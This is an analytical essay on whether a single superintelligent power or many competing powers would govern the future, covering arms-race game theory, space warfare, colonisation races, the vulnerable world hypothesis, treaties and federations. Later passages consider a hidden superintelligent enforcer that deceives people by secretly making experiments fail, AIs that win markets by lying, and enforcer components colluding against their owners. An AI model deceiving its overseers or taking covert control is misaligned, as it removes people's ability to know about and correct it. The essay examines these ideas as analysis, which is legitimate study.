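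Palladium's essay also makes a mathematical argument. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of rules capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An AI that refused to build a successor until it had proved that all of the successor's proofs were sound could therefore build only successors that used a weaker set of rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, spent years looking for designs that would avoid such obstacles. The essay treats the institute's failure to find one as a sign that stable rational agency may be impossible.

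The theorem limits what an AI can prove, and a ruler may not need proof. Engineers trust aircraft because of tests and redundant parts, and a ruler could accept a one-in-a-trillion chance that its successor would betray it. One of the theorems the essay lists, Löb's theorem, even makes cooperation easier in some cases. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, studies programs that can read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so P would be true. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

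Two data centres that run simple, readable programs could use this result to stay at peace. Today's AI systems consist of billions of numbers that nobody can reason about in this way, so the result shows only that such a peace is logically possible.

A ruler could avoid many of the problems the essay describes by forbidding change. If it stopped inventing things, its founding concepts would stay clear and no department would gain a new source of power. A singleton could stagnate without being overtaken because it would have no rivals. The most durable singleton may therefore be one that keeps the world much as it found it, since continuing to explore and redesign itself would make it more likely to split.

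### Threats that no ruler can avert

Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) raises a different objection, to Bostrom's requirement that a singleton be able to prevent any threat to its existence. A "universal inevitable threat" would destroy every possible agency whatever it did, so if one exists, nothing can literally meet the definition. The most likely example is heat death, when the universe has used up its usable energy and no computer or brain can work. Another is a Big Rip, in which accelerating expansion would tear all matter apart. Space might also be in an unstable state. If part of it fell into a more stable one, the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

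These threats don't favour many powers over one, since they would end both. But they do make "for ever" the wrong standard. Stars will probably keep forming for about 100 trillion years, and a government that lasted a thousandth of that time would outlast every human institution by a factor of millions. The essay also points out that a threat someone chooses to cause isn't inevitable, because they could have refrained. Civil war and badly designed successors are therefore not inevitable threats, and a competent ruler could hope to prevent them.

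### Ruling across 100,000 light years

Distance may be a more practical limit. Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune, which would be no great obstacle to government. Spain kept the Philippines for more than three centuries, even though its officials in Manila could wait two years for a reply from Madrid. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a colony there would wait more than eight years for an answer. A ruler on one side of the Galaxy would learn of a rebellion on the other about 100,000 years late, and any fleet it sent would take even longer to arrive.

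A distant colony would therefore have to follow the goals its founders gave it, because nobody at home could correct it in time. If every colony kept the same values, they might together still count as one agency in Bostrom's broad sense, but they would have to be extremely reliable. If each colony had a one-in-a-million chance per year of abandoning its original goals, about 10% would do so within 100,000 years. With a colony at each of 100 billion stars, nearly ten billion would become new powers before news of the first had crossed the Galaxy.

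The ruler would have to cut the risk below 10⁻¹⁶ per colony per year to expect fewer than one defection in that time. On the earlier figures, seven copies of the stored goals would protect them well enough from random errors, although five would not. But a colony might also change because it learned something, met someone or interpreted its instructions differently. A ruler that cared most about staying in control might settle only a few nearby stars, or none.

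The expansion of the universe will eventually carry most other galaxies out of reach. Settlers there could then no longer exchange messages with home, so even a perfect singleton that spread that far would become many singletons.

### Attack and defence between the stars

A ruler's ability to punish a breakaway colony depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that a prepared defender would usually win, though he warns that he is not a physicist and could be wrong about specifics. He considers a war between civilisations in two neighbouring galaxies, each using the energy of all the stars in its galaxy.

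The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser. If it could combine the output of stars across its galaxy, it might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. Tearing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in roughly a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin's figure of a few microseconds seems to be a mistake.) The defender would have no warning, because no sign of the attack could arrive before the beam. But the attacker would have to aim using old information. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so a beam fired from there would arrive five million years after the light used to aim it had left the target. It could hit a star or a planet on a regular orbit, but would almost certainly miss a space station that had changed course at random.

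Missiles travelling at close to the speed of light could steer towards a moving target, but they would arrive after the light from their launch. If a missile travels d light years at a fraction v of light speed, a defender who sees the launch has d(1/v − 1) years to prepare.

| Distance | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest star (4.2 light years) | About 6 months | About 15 days |
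| Across the Galaxy (100,000 light years) | About 11,000 years | About 1,000 years |
| Andromeda (2.5 million light years) | About 280,000 years | About 25,000 years |

The defender only has to make the missile miss. A sideways push of one metre per second, a century before impact, would move it more than three million kilometres off course. Launching a one-tonne missile at 90% of light speed takes at least 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, while the laser light needed to give it that push carries about 7 × 10¹¹ joules, less than a hundred-millionth as much. The missile could correct its course, so the defender would have to keep pushing it or destroy its sensors, but the defender could do a great deal of both before using as much energy as the attacker.

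An invasion fleet would be in the worst position because it has to stop. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that the ships cannot count on finding anything at their destination to slow them down, so they must carry fuel for braking and more fuel to accelerate that fuel. The amount depends on the engine. A rocket with an exhaust speed of a tenth of the speed of light, braking from 90% of light speed, would need a mass of about 2.5 million tonnes at the start of braking for every tonne that arrived. Its exhaust would also be visible for thousands of years to defenders armed with lasers.

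To benefit from all this, defenders would have to leave their planets and live in billions of moving habitats, with sensors far outside the galaxy and hidden weapons for retaliation. They would also have to hunt down any self-replicating machines that slipped through. A civilisation that stayed around its star, as humanity does now, would be an easy target. Wiblin suggests that Earth's survival is evidence that no genocidal civilisation is nearby.

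The case for defence is much weaker at short range. Defenders at neighbouring stars would have only days or months of warning, and within the Solar System attackers may even have the advantage. Satellites follow predictable orbits and have no cover, and a cheap projectile can wreck an expensive structure. Some military theorists think assets near Earth can only be defended by counterattacking immediately. The analysis of war between galaxies also assumes that all weapons will be based on known physics. People who first imagined aircraft as boats in the sky made a similar assumption and were wrong about how aircraft would behave.

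If defenders have the advantage over attackers, a colony that abandons its founders' goals can keep its independence. A singleton that wanted to stay unified would have to get its colonies' goals right before they left, and several powers that had already settled different regions could stay separate almost indefinitely. Wiblin expects a patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. Conquest would usually use more resources than it gained, so even an AI whose only goal was making paperclips could make more of them by staying at home. A civilisation that valued its neighbour's destruction for its own sake might attack anyway.

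If attacking is easier than defending, no colony is safe from its neighbours, and each has a reason to strike first. A central power would want to forbid independent colonies or keep weapons aimed at them. The threat of retaliation might still deter war, but only if a colony could hide enough weapons to strike back after being attacked. An advantage for attackers could leave large parts of the Galaxy empty instead of uniting it, because slow travel and outdated information would prevent the winner from governing what it had conquered.

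Attack could also have the advantage inside the Solar System while defence has it everywhere else. The decisive struggle would then be over who gets to leave. A power that could stop its rivals from launching colony ships might end up with almost everything within reach, even if it never conquered them at home. It would have to keep up the blockade until its own settlements could defend themselves, which could take thousands of years for nearby stars and millions for other galaxies. The rivals would have strong reason to form a coalition against it before the first ships left.

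## Which problems need a single power, and would something less do?

Some reasons to want a single power are better than the hope of being the one that wins. Bostrom thinks independent powers may be unable to stop arms races, a wasteful race to settle space, the seizure of extreme wealth or power by a small group, and evolution towards ways of life that nobody would choose. He later added to this list inventions that would let a few people destroy civilisation. How much authority is needed to solve each problem depends on why independent powers fail to solve it themselves.

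### Arms races

Suppose two powers, A and B, each have 10 units of resources. Arming uses 3 units, and an armed power can take 5 from an unarmed one. If both are armed, neither can take anything. The table shows what each ends up with, A's figure first.

| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays unarmed** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A arms** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

A gains 2 by arming, whether or not B arms. B is in the same position, so both arm and end up with 7, although they could have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

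Two powers that would never attack have an easier problem, and they need reassurance more than they need a ruler. If A is peaceful, it keeps 10 when neither side arms and 7 when it buys weapons it never uses. Arming is better for A only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to arm and attack.

An enforcer can help the less peaceful ones by punishing whoever arms. If it catches cheats with probability p and fines them F, arming is no longer worthwhile once pF is greater than 2. An enforcer that catches half of all cheats must therefore fine them more than 4.

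Powers that expect to deal with each other for a long time may not need an enforcer. Suppose each stays unarmed until the other arms, and then arms for good. Suppose also that arming first gains a power 2 in the first year but loses it 3 in every later year. If there is always a chance δ that their dealings continue for another year, a power gains nothing overall by arming first as long as 3δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, so δ must be at least 40%. But the case for an enforcer is strongest where a power that armed first could take everything at once, because its victim could never retaliate.

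Better defences would also help. If an armed power could take only 2 from an unarmed one, nobody would pay 3 for weapons.

The Cold War shows how far powers can get without any of this. The United States and the Soviet Union built arsenals that peaked at a combined total of about 70,000 warheads in 1986. By the mid-1960s each had missiles that could survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, so neither could gain by striking first. This made war less likely but did not stop the spending. Bostrom estimates in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that they could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons. He also imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and launches were hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then have survived, and fear that the other side would do so could have been enough to start a war.

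A race can also make people accept dangers they would refuse if they could all wait. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it wouldn't. Bostrom asks what the Americans would have done if the calculations had instead shown a 1% chance of this, and settling the matter would have taken another ten years of study. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait.

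### The race for the stars

A race between two ships for an empty star system can have the same structure. Suppose the system is worth 10, a slow ship costs 1 and a fast ship costs 4. A fast ship always beats a slow one, and two ships of the same speed have an even chance of winning. If both sides send slow ships, each gets 4 on average. If both send fast ships, each gets 1 on average. If only one side sends a fast ship, that side gets 6 and the other gets −1. Each of these payoffs is 6 less than the matching figure in the table, so the incentives are the same and both sides send fast ships.

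Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) worked out where such a race would lead after very many generations. In his model, ships fly to "oases" such as stars, build colonies there and launch more ships. Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, so whoever lands first keeps the place. Colonies differ in their values and choose when to leave and how fast to fly. Technology no longer improves, and settlement has gone on long enough that selection determines who is at the front.

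Let R be the resources that a colony can spend on ships, C the cost of each ship, and A the number of ships it must launch for one to arrive safely. On average the colony founds

G = R / (C × A)

new colonies, if it finds empty places for them. The colonists at the front are the ones who advance fastest while keeping G at 1 or more.

An example shows why the colonists end up with almost no survivors to spare. Suppose each flight covers 100 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 200 years, and one ship in a hundred survives. A patient colony waits 100 years, launches 1,000 ships and founds ten colonies. An impatient one waits 50 years, launches only 100 ships and founds one. The patient colonists therefore advance 100 light years every 300 years, while the impatient ones take 250. At a distance of 100,000 light years, the patient colonists arrive 50,000 years after the impatient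 ones.

Whenever a lineage at the front has more surviving ships than it needs, another can overtake it by sacrificing some survivors for speed. This competition continues until, on average, only one of the ships launched by a colony at the front founds another colony. Hanson also finds that colonists would value tougher ships very highly. If the risk is constant, a million ships that can fly twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

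Hanson compares the result of the race to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry have no time to collect all of a star's light or mine it for matter, so much would remain. Bostrom's summary, that the race would burn up the cosmic commons, is therefore a little too strong. The larger loss may be in how people live, because colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' values try to catch up with the front instead of building civilisations that last. Slower settlers with other values might later use what the first wave left, but Hanson did not model them in detail.

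Hanson's result depends on many generations of settlement. A lineage that leaves 1% more descendants per generation outnumbers an otherwise equal one by about 21,000 to one after a thousand generations, but by only 2% after two. *Relativistic Colonization* describes a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which a single solar system sends a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. *Space races* contrasts this kind of settlement, which needs limited resources and few generations, with Hanson's. But the plan does not maximize speed, so competition among the settlers might still push them towards a more wasteful approach.

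Property rights would remove the reason to race for territory, but Hanson thinks they would be especially hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Enforcement would be harder still if defence has the advantage between the stars, because a latecomer with a valid claim could not evict whoever landed first. That advantage would therefore make the race worse, even though it would let many powers survive.

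An agreement before anyone leaves is more promising. In a later chapter, Hanson (2008) writes that conduct on the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. All the first ships would leave from the Solar System, where there might be only a few launch sites. The powers there could divide the stars among themselves and inspect each ship before launch, including the instructions it would follow on arrival. They could do this without governing the Galaxy, but they would have to be very thorough, because a single fast ship that escaped could found a lineage that overtook all the others.

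### A prize for one winner

Extreme inequality differs from an arms race because the winner doesn't regret the outcome. Suppose two companies each have an even chance of building a superintelligence that brings its owner 100 units of wealth, and the loser gets nothing. If each company values wealth by its square root, a fortune four times as large is only twice as good. Each then values the gamble at 5 and an equal split at about 7. Before the outcome is known, each would prefer any guaranteed share above 25 units to the gamble.

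Rivals would have to agree while the outcome of the race was still in doubt, because a clear leader has nothing to gain by sharing. Bostrom makes a similar point that a singleton people set up in advance could share the benefits more equally than one the winner creates for itself. A profit-sharing contract might achieve as much, but a court would struggle to enforce it against a company that could defeat every government. An AI that always values twice as many resources twice as much also has no reason to prefer a split, unless it avoids losses from racing.

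### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded many physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. In Bostrom's optimistic version of what follows, people abandon the cities, and the police raid homes for forbidden materials and may execute anyone found with them on the spot.

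Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn also contains a black ball, a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

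Not every black ball would call for the same kind of authority.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Almost perfect policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by striking first | Missiles that cannot survive a surprise attack | An authority that can overrule states |
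| Very many people each do slight damage | Emissions that warm the Earth by 15 or 20 °C | An authority that can overrule states, with ordinary policing |
| An invention has a hidden risk that everyone misjudges | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | Greater caution, if anyone thinks to apply it |

The police would have to stop nearly every attacker. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive losing eight cities, but not eight plagues that each killed billions.

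Making people less destructive would help surprisingly little. Suppose the number of attackers needed to wreck civilisation could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new figure and the old one, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would reduce this kind of risk by perhaps 5 or 10%.

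He describes what sufficient policing might look like. Everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and human officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

Hanson doubted the premise in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had seen no figures showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, though many people say they can. He also worried that people reason badly about policy when they focus on very unlikely extremes, as judges are said to make bad law from unusual cases. His first point would matter less if the danger came from a sudden discovery, as Szilard's did, because such a discovery need not follow an earlier trend. The second is harder to answer, since a government could use an imaginary weapon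 to justify making people wear surveillance collars.

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, accepts that new technologies are giving small groups unprecedented power to attack. But Torres doubts that state surveillance would be enough, because the same technologies weaken the state's ability to enforce any law. From our present position, Torres sees only one plausible escape, a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract.

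Besides weak states, this conclusion requires a superintelligence that can do what states using less capable AI could not, and that arrives before the worst attacks. If AI lowered the cost of detection faster than it made attacks easier, ordinary governments might manage. If it didn't, the worst attacks might happen before the new ruler took over.

Rendall (2024), in *Will we need a machine overlord after all?*, cites Torres's chapter alongside Shiping Tang's work on the security dilemma and Robert Jervis's on loss aversion. In a security dilemma, a state that arms only to protect itself frightens its neighbours into arming too. Similarly, a state that built a supersingleton to stop terrorists would look to its rivals as though it meant to rule them. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain, suggests that those rivals would run great risks to keep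 their independence. Building a supersingleton to prevent a terrorist catastrophe could therefore provoke a war.

### Treaties with inspectors

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, worries about the same reaction. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, she warns that the mere prospect of one project taking over the world might lead nuclear powers to attack first. She argues that people have neglected the possibility that many powers would be safer than one, not that they certainly would be. Treaties are the obvious first step because states already know how to make them.

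Inspectors can enforce a treaty only if they can see what it forbids. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The 1972 convention against biological weapons did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded a secret germ-weapons programme after signing it. Missiles are hard to hide, but a laboratory that grows germs for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines.

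A treaty can prevent a surprise attack if the other parties can notice a violation and respond before the forbidden weapon is finished. If inspectors visit every 30 days and the other parties need 20 days to respond, they can act in time against a weapon that takes 60 days to build, but not against one that a superintelligence could build in ten. Inspectors could count large data centres and measure their electricity use, but they might miss an algorithm that let a small data centre do the work of a large one.

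States also refuse inspections because inspectors learn secrets. Duettmann wants more research on tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. She has people's privacy in mind, but a state might use such a proof to show that it had obeyed a limit on training AI without revealing the AI's design.

Treaties can therefore reasonably address slow, visible arms races and divide space among the few powers able to launch. They do little to stop a person who can build a devastating weapon from glass and a battery, because treaties bind states, not individuals. Every country could promise to police its own citizens, but if a single one refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, everyone else would be exposed to a plague. Bostrom also points out that treaties take a long time. By the time one reluctant country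 is ready to join, another may have changed its mind, and the dangerous invention may already be on the internet.

### Promises between machines

Duettmann divides the cost of cooperation into finding a partner, bargaining with them and making them keep their word. A personal AI that acted for its owner, as a lawyer or trustee does, could search constantly for deals and negotiate terms with other people's AIs. If the AIs could read each other's code, each could also check in advance what the other would do. The programs that use Löb's theorem to prove that they will both cooperate are a simple case. Many self-defeating situations would then need no central broker.

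Suppose ten powers can each pay 3 toward a shared project, and each payment gives all ten a benefit of 1. If all ten pay, each receives 10, for a net gain of 7. If only one pays, it loses 2. Each could write into its code a pledge to pay if and only if all the others do. Any refusal would then cancel the project and leave the refuser with nothing, so all ten join.

The pledge works because everyone's consent is necessary. If nine powers would go ahead anyway, the tenth could refuse, enjoy a benefit of 9 and contribute nothing. With only ten powers, the other nine can probably refuse to act until all ten join. With eight billion people, requiring unanimity would let one unreasonable person block the agreement, and a lower threshold would allow free riding again.

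AIs that could make unbreakable promises could also make unbreakable threats. An AI might commit to destroying a planet unless others paid it, and show them its code to prove it. The threat would be pointless if its victims had already committed never to pay, so each side would want to commit first. If both committed at the same moment to incompatible demands, they would have to carry out threats that neither wanted to. To be believed, an AI would also have to show that the code it published was the code it was running, and that it had no hidden copies with other plans.

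These promises would be most useful where later enforcement was impossible. The builders of an interstellar ship could install a commitment to respect other people's stars, and other powers could check that commitment before launch. A company racing to build superintelligence could design the AI to share its gains, so that the promise held even when no court could enforce it. Neither method would bind a human terrorist or an AI built in secret.

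### Federations

A federation permanently takes some decisions away from its members. It can share out a great fortune better than a treaty can, because it can tax the winner and spend the money on everyone else. Members can also vote to change its rules when a new danger appears, instead of negotiating from the beginning.

A federation's members will obey it only if it can make them. Under the Articles of Confederation, which the American states ratified in 1781, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and the states often sent much less than it asked for. The constitution that replaced the Articles gave Congress the power to tax. When eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, the federal government stopped them by force, in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Britain left the European Union peacefully in 2020 because the EU's treaty lets any member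 withdraw.

A federation of superintelligent powers would face this choice in a harsher form. If members could leave with their weapons, the federation could not guarantee an end to arms races. If they couldn't leave, they would have a single ruler for most purposes, even if they elected it. The best case might be a federation in which no member was nearly as strong as the rest combined. The others could then restrain any one member without a separate army, as long as they noticed the threat in time and didn't split into opposing sides.

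### An enforcer with a few rules

Bostrom's quiet singleton would guarantee only background conditions such as security. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* supports a slightly broader authority, one that can prevent great-power wars, control the most dangerous technologies and the races to develop them, and deal with the worst shared problems, such as extreme global warming. This authority need not be able to make states cooperate on many other issues. Bostrom writes that, in principle, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in a dire emergency would be enough.

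Such an enforcer could end arms races, protect claims to distant stars if it controlled the launch sites, and stop a state from seizing the world. It would do nothing about extreme fortunes acquired peacefully, unless one of its rules required sharing. Even a short list of rules could require a lot of interference. Banning tanks would require the enforcer to watch tank factories, but banning plagues that anyone can make in a kitchen would require it to watch every kitchen.

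It would also make mistakes. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners. A superintelligence might judge people much more accurately, but to do so it would need to know them very well.

Duettmann describes an engineering principle that could keep an enforcer within its limits. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, gives each part of a computer only the access it needs for its task. A hacker who breaks into one part cannot reach the others, and mathematicians have proved that this separation holds. An enforcer could be divided in the same way, with one machine looking for weapons, another deciding whether they broke a rule and a third destroying them. If different states controlled each machine, none could rule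 alone. But the proof covers a small program with a precise specification, and superintelligent parts might persuade each other to work together against their owners.

### Separate territories

People who disagree about how to live may not need a common ruler. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick proposes a "framework for utopia", in which people form whatever communities they like and anyone may leave. He starts with a thought experiment in which each person can create a world by imagining it, and anyone in that world can imagine another and move there. Only worlds that nobody wants to leave will last. Founders who try to keep most of the benefits for themselves lose their members to worlds that offer better terms.

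Competition for members could therefore limit local tyranny without anyone having to say what the best life is. A wasteful or cruel community would lose people, who could tell others about it. With the resources of space, communities could vary much more than those on Earth do. For example, one might ban AI entirely, and another might consist only of uploads.

The arrangement works less well for people their community doesn't need. A worker can threaten to leave because the employer would lose their work, but a territory run by machines might benefit if people left, and other territories might not accept them. Children can't leave until they know other places to live exist. Leaving also wouldn't protect anyone from a weapon that could reach every territory.

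In Nautilus, Torres drew on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that settling the universe could raise the probability of human annihilation. In this picture, colonies fear one another as people do in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, rejects the picture as largely flawed. The danger may depend on distance, since territories that would be safe neighbours light years apart could be deadly to each other in the same solar system.

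Nozick's framework includes a central authority that stops communities from invading one another and protects each person's right to leave. Separate territories thus settle how people should live but still need someone to keep the borders open, at least until the territories are too far apart to fight.

### Is a limited enforcer already a singleton?

An enforcer that could bind every state could presumably also defeat any attempt to remove it, and if it could destroy any army, it could demand taxes too. It would then have both powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if it never used the second. Most limited enforcers are therefore singletons that interfere very little. An enforcer whose machines could only shoot down missiles would be an exception, provided its owners could not rebuild them for other purposes.

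The arrangements that leave force with the members fall short of a singleton. If five equal powers share the world's weapons, any four can punish the fifth, but no one rules all five. This may be enough to control an arms race in which cheating takes months, or to enforce an agreement about launches that they can all observe. It is not enough if one power can win before the others notice, or if eight people with a home-made plague can do as much harm as an army once did. Those dangers come closest to requiring a single power, and Bostrom's case depends more on how likely they are than on how many problems he lists.

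People living under a limited enforcer might still see a world of many powers. Suppose a superintelligence secretly prevents nuclear war and the spread of easily made weapons, but leaves everything else to human states. Those states sign treaties, compete for trade and quarrel over borders, and their historians attribute the long peace to a balance of power. This world combines all three futures, because it is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, looks multipolar to everyone in it, and has a hidden overlord.

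Hiding would make the enforcer worse at stopping arms races, because a threat deters only people who know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but the attack comes before the Soviets have announced the machine. States under a hidden enforcer would keep paying for weapons that it would never let them use, and would end up with 7 each instead of 10. An open enforcer could tell them in advance that buying the weapons would be pointless.

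If nuclear weapons were easy to make, an enforcer would benefit from secrecy. Szilard could not have asked physicists to avoid a dangerous experiment without drawing their attention to it, and a public ban would also have drawn attention to it. A hidden enforcer could make the experiment fail whenever someone tried it, and the physicists would conclude that the idea didn't work.

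## Can humans and good values survive among competing superintelligences?

Superintelligences could compete however they liked in a multipolar world without an enforcer, and in any way the rules allowed under an enforcer with only a few rules. Humans would lose most direct contests with them. But people often get what they want through others more capable than themselves, so the things humans care about might do better than human workers.

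### Labour, values and what people value

Suppose a woman leaves her fortune to a trust that looks after old donkeys. Vets and stable hands do the work, her wishes guide it, and the donkeys are what she valued. The donkeys can't pay for their care and the woman is dead, but the arrangement works as long as the trustees do what she asked.

Once machines can do every job better and more cheaply, human labour will almost certainly be uncompetitive. Some customers may insist on a human barber, but if nobody earns wages, they will need some other income to pay him. Human values could still compete without human labour if each person had AIs that earned money, fought off threats and brought back the proceeds for their owner to spend.

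Humans and good values can survive this competition only if AIs are aligned, and aligning them may put careful builders at a disadvantage. It is easier to train an AI to get clicks than to improve people's lives, because clicks are easy to count. Better engineering might remove that disadvantage, but other disadvantages come from the values themselves. An AI whose owner doesn't want it to lie may lose customers to one that lies well, however good its engineers were.

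### Two kinds of harmful competition

Arms races and the race for the stars that Hanson modelled both leave everyone worse off than an agreement they could have reached. Even a competitor with terrible values would want to end such a race. An AI that wants only paperclips, for example, has a reason to sign a treaty because it can't make paperclips from a star it burned to get ahead.

Competition can also favour worse values without harming the winners. If AIs that lie take over a market from AIs that don't, the liars have no reason to agree to a change, so unbreakable promises between machines would not help here, though they could end many arms races. Somebody has to stop the winners, or agents with good values have to find a way to compete with them.

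### The strategy-stealing assumption

According to the strategy-stealing assumption, agents with good values can always compete because they can copy whatever their rivals do. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board, exactly one of them must win, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if she had moved second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

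Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI in 2019. Suppose a humane AI and a paperclip-making AI are equally capable and each hold half of the world's resources. If the paperclip maker gains power by building factories and settling planets, the humane AI can do the same. They behave alike until the end, when they use their resources for different goals. The humane AI should therefore keep about half of the resources, or about 90% if humane AIs started with 90%.

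The assumption fails when an agent can't copy the winning strategy without giving up what it wants. The extreme case is an AI that wants only to expand. Suppose burning a star would get its next ships to their destination 1% sooner. A humane AI would refuse, and so would the paperclip maker, because a burned star can't be used to support good lives or make paperclips. The expander would burn every star it reached. It might agree to divide territory with its rivals if it feared losing a war, but they could offer it nothing in exchange for sparing the stars in its share, because it has no other use for them.

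Good agents also have more ordinary handicaps. They may refuse to torture prisoners or break promises. They may have to protect frail humans, whom an enemy could kill with a plague that doesn't harm machines. Some bad ideas may spread more easily than good ones. An AI that obeys its owner also has to carry out the owner's bad decisions. If the owner prefers a comfortable year to a strong position a century later, the AI will end up weaker than one that plans for the century.

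Caution about successors could be another handicap. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes 30 days to build, and a careful AI spends three more days checking that its successor shares its values. After three years, the careful AI has produced 33 generations and a careless one has produced 36, so the careless one's latest successor is eight times as capable as the careful one's. That successor may want something quite different from the original AI, which then hasn't really won. But some AIs might be content for any descendant to inherit the world, and they would lose nothing by skipping the check.

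These examples show that the assumption can't hold against every possible rival, because someone can invent an opponent with an advantage over almost any set of values. But it only has to hold against the rivals that agents actually face, which are those that somebody builds or that evolve. Bad values also bring disadvantages, since an AI that nobody trusts will get worse terms in every deal. An expander might still emerge gradually. If an AI that slightly enjoys growth for its own sake outcompetes one that treats growth only as a means, its successors may come to enjoy growth more and more.

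### What a small disadvantage costs

Suppose a humane power spends a little of its income on looking after people and grows by 1.98% a year, while a ruthless rival grows by 2.00%. If they start equal, the rival is (1.02/1.0198)ᵗ times as large after t years. This ratio is only about 1.02 after a century, but it is about 7 after 10,000 years and about 18,000 after 50,000.

However, nothing can grow by 2% a year for 10,000 years. It would become about 10⁸⁶ times as large, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Humanity now uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. At 2% a year, a ruthless power that started with that much would be using the Sun's whole output after about 1,550 years, when it would be only 35% ahead of its humane rival. But if the humane power had a larger handicap and grew by only 1.5% a year, the ruthless one would be about 2,000 times as large by the same date.

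After that, expansion depends on how fast ships can travel. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that even settlers who spread in every direction at the speed of light would not gain resources exponentially. A lineage that expands at speed v for a time t fills a sphere of volume (4/3)π(vt)³. A lineage that is 1% slower fills about 97% as much volume (0.99³), however long both expand.

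This is true only if each has open space to expand into. If both leave the same star for the same destinations, the faster one arrives first everywhere. Suppose instead that they leave at the same time from stars a distance D apart, that ships can pass through each other's territory, and that whoever reaches a star first keeps it. The slower lineage gets every star whose distance from its own home is less than 0.99 times the distance from its rival's home. Those stars lie within a ball of radius

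0.99D / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50D

If the two homes are 4.2 light years apart, the ball is about 210 light years in radius and contains roughly 150,000 stars. The faster lineage surrounds it and takes everything outside it.

Dividing up the directions before anyone leaves could therefore matter far more to the slower lineage than making its ships a little faster. An agreement could even give it a long time to think first. If it spent 10,000 years deciding what it valued and then set off at the same speed as its rival, after a billion years it would have filled about 99.997% as much open space, whereas without an agreement it would find its rival already at every star it reached.

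### Evolution without humans in mind

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two scenarios for what competition might do to minds. In the first, uploads begin to buy services that they used to perform in their own heads. They rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and eventually one that makes decisions about their personal lives. Those who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and fall behind. The result might be a rich, technologically brilliant society with no conscious beings. In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious, but competition leaves them no time for anything except dull, repetitive work.

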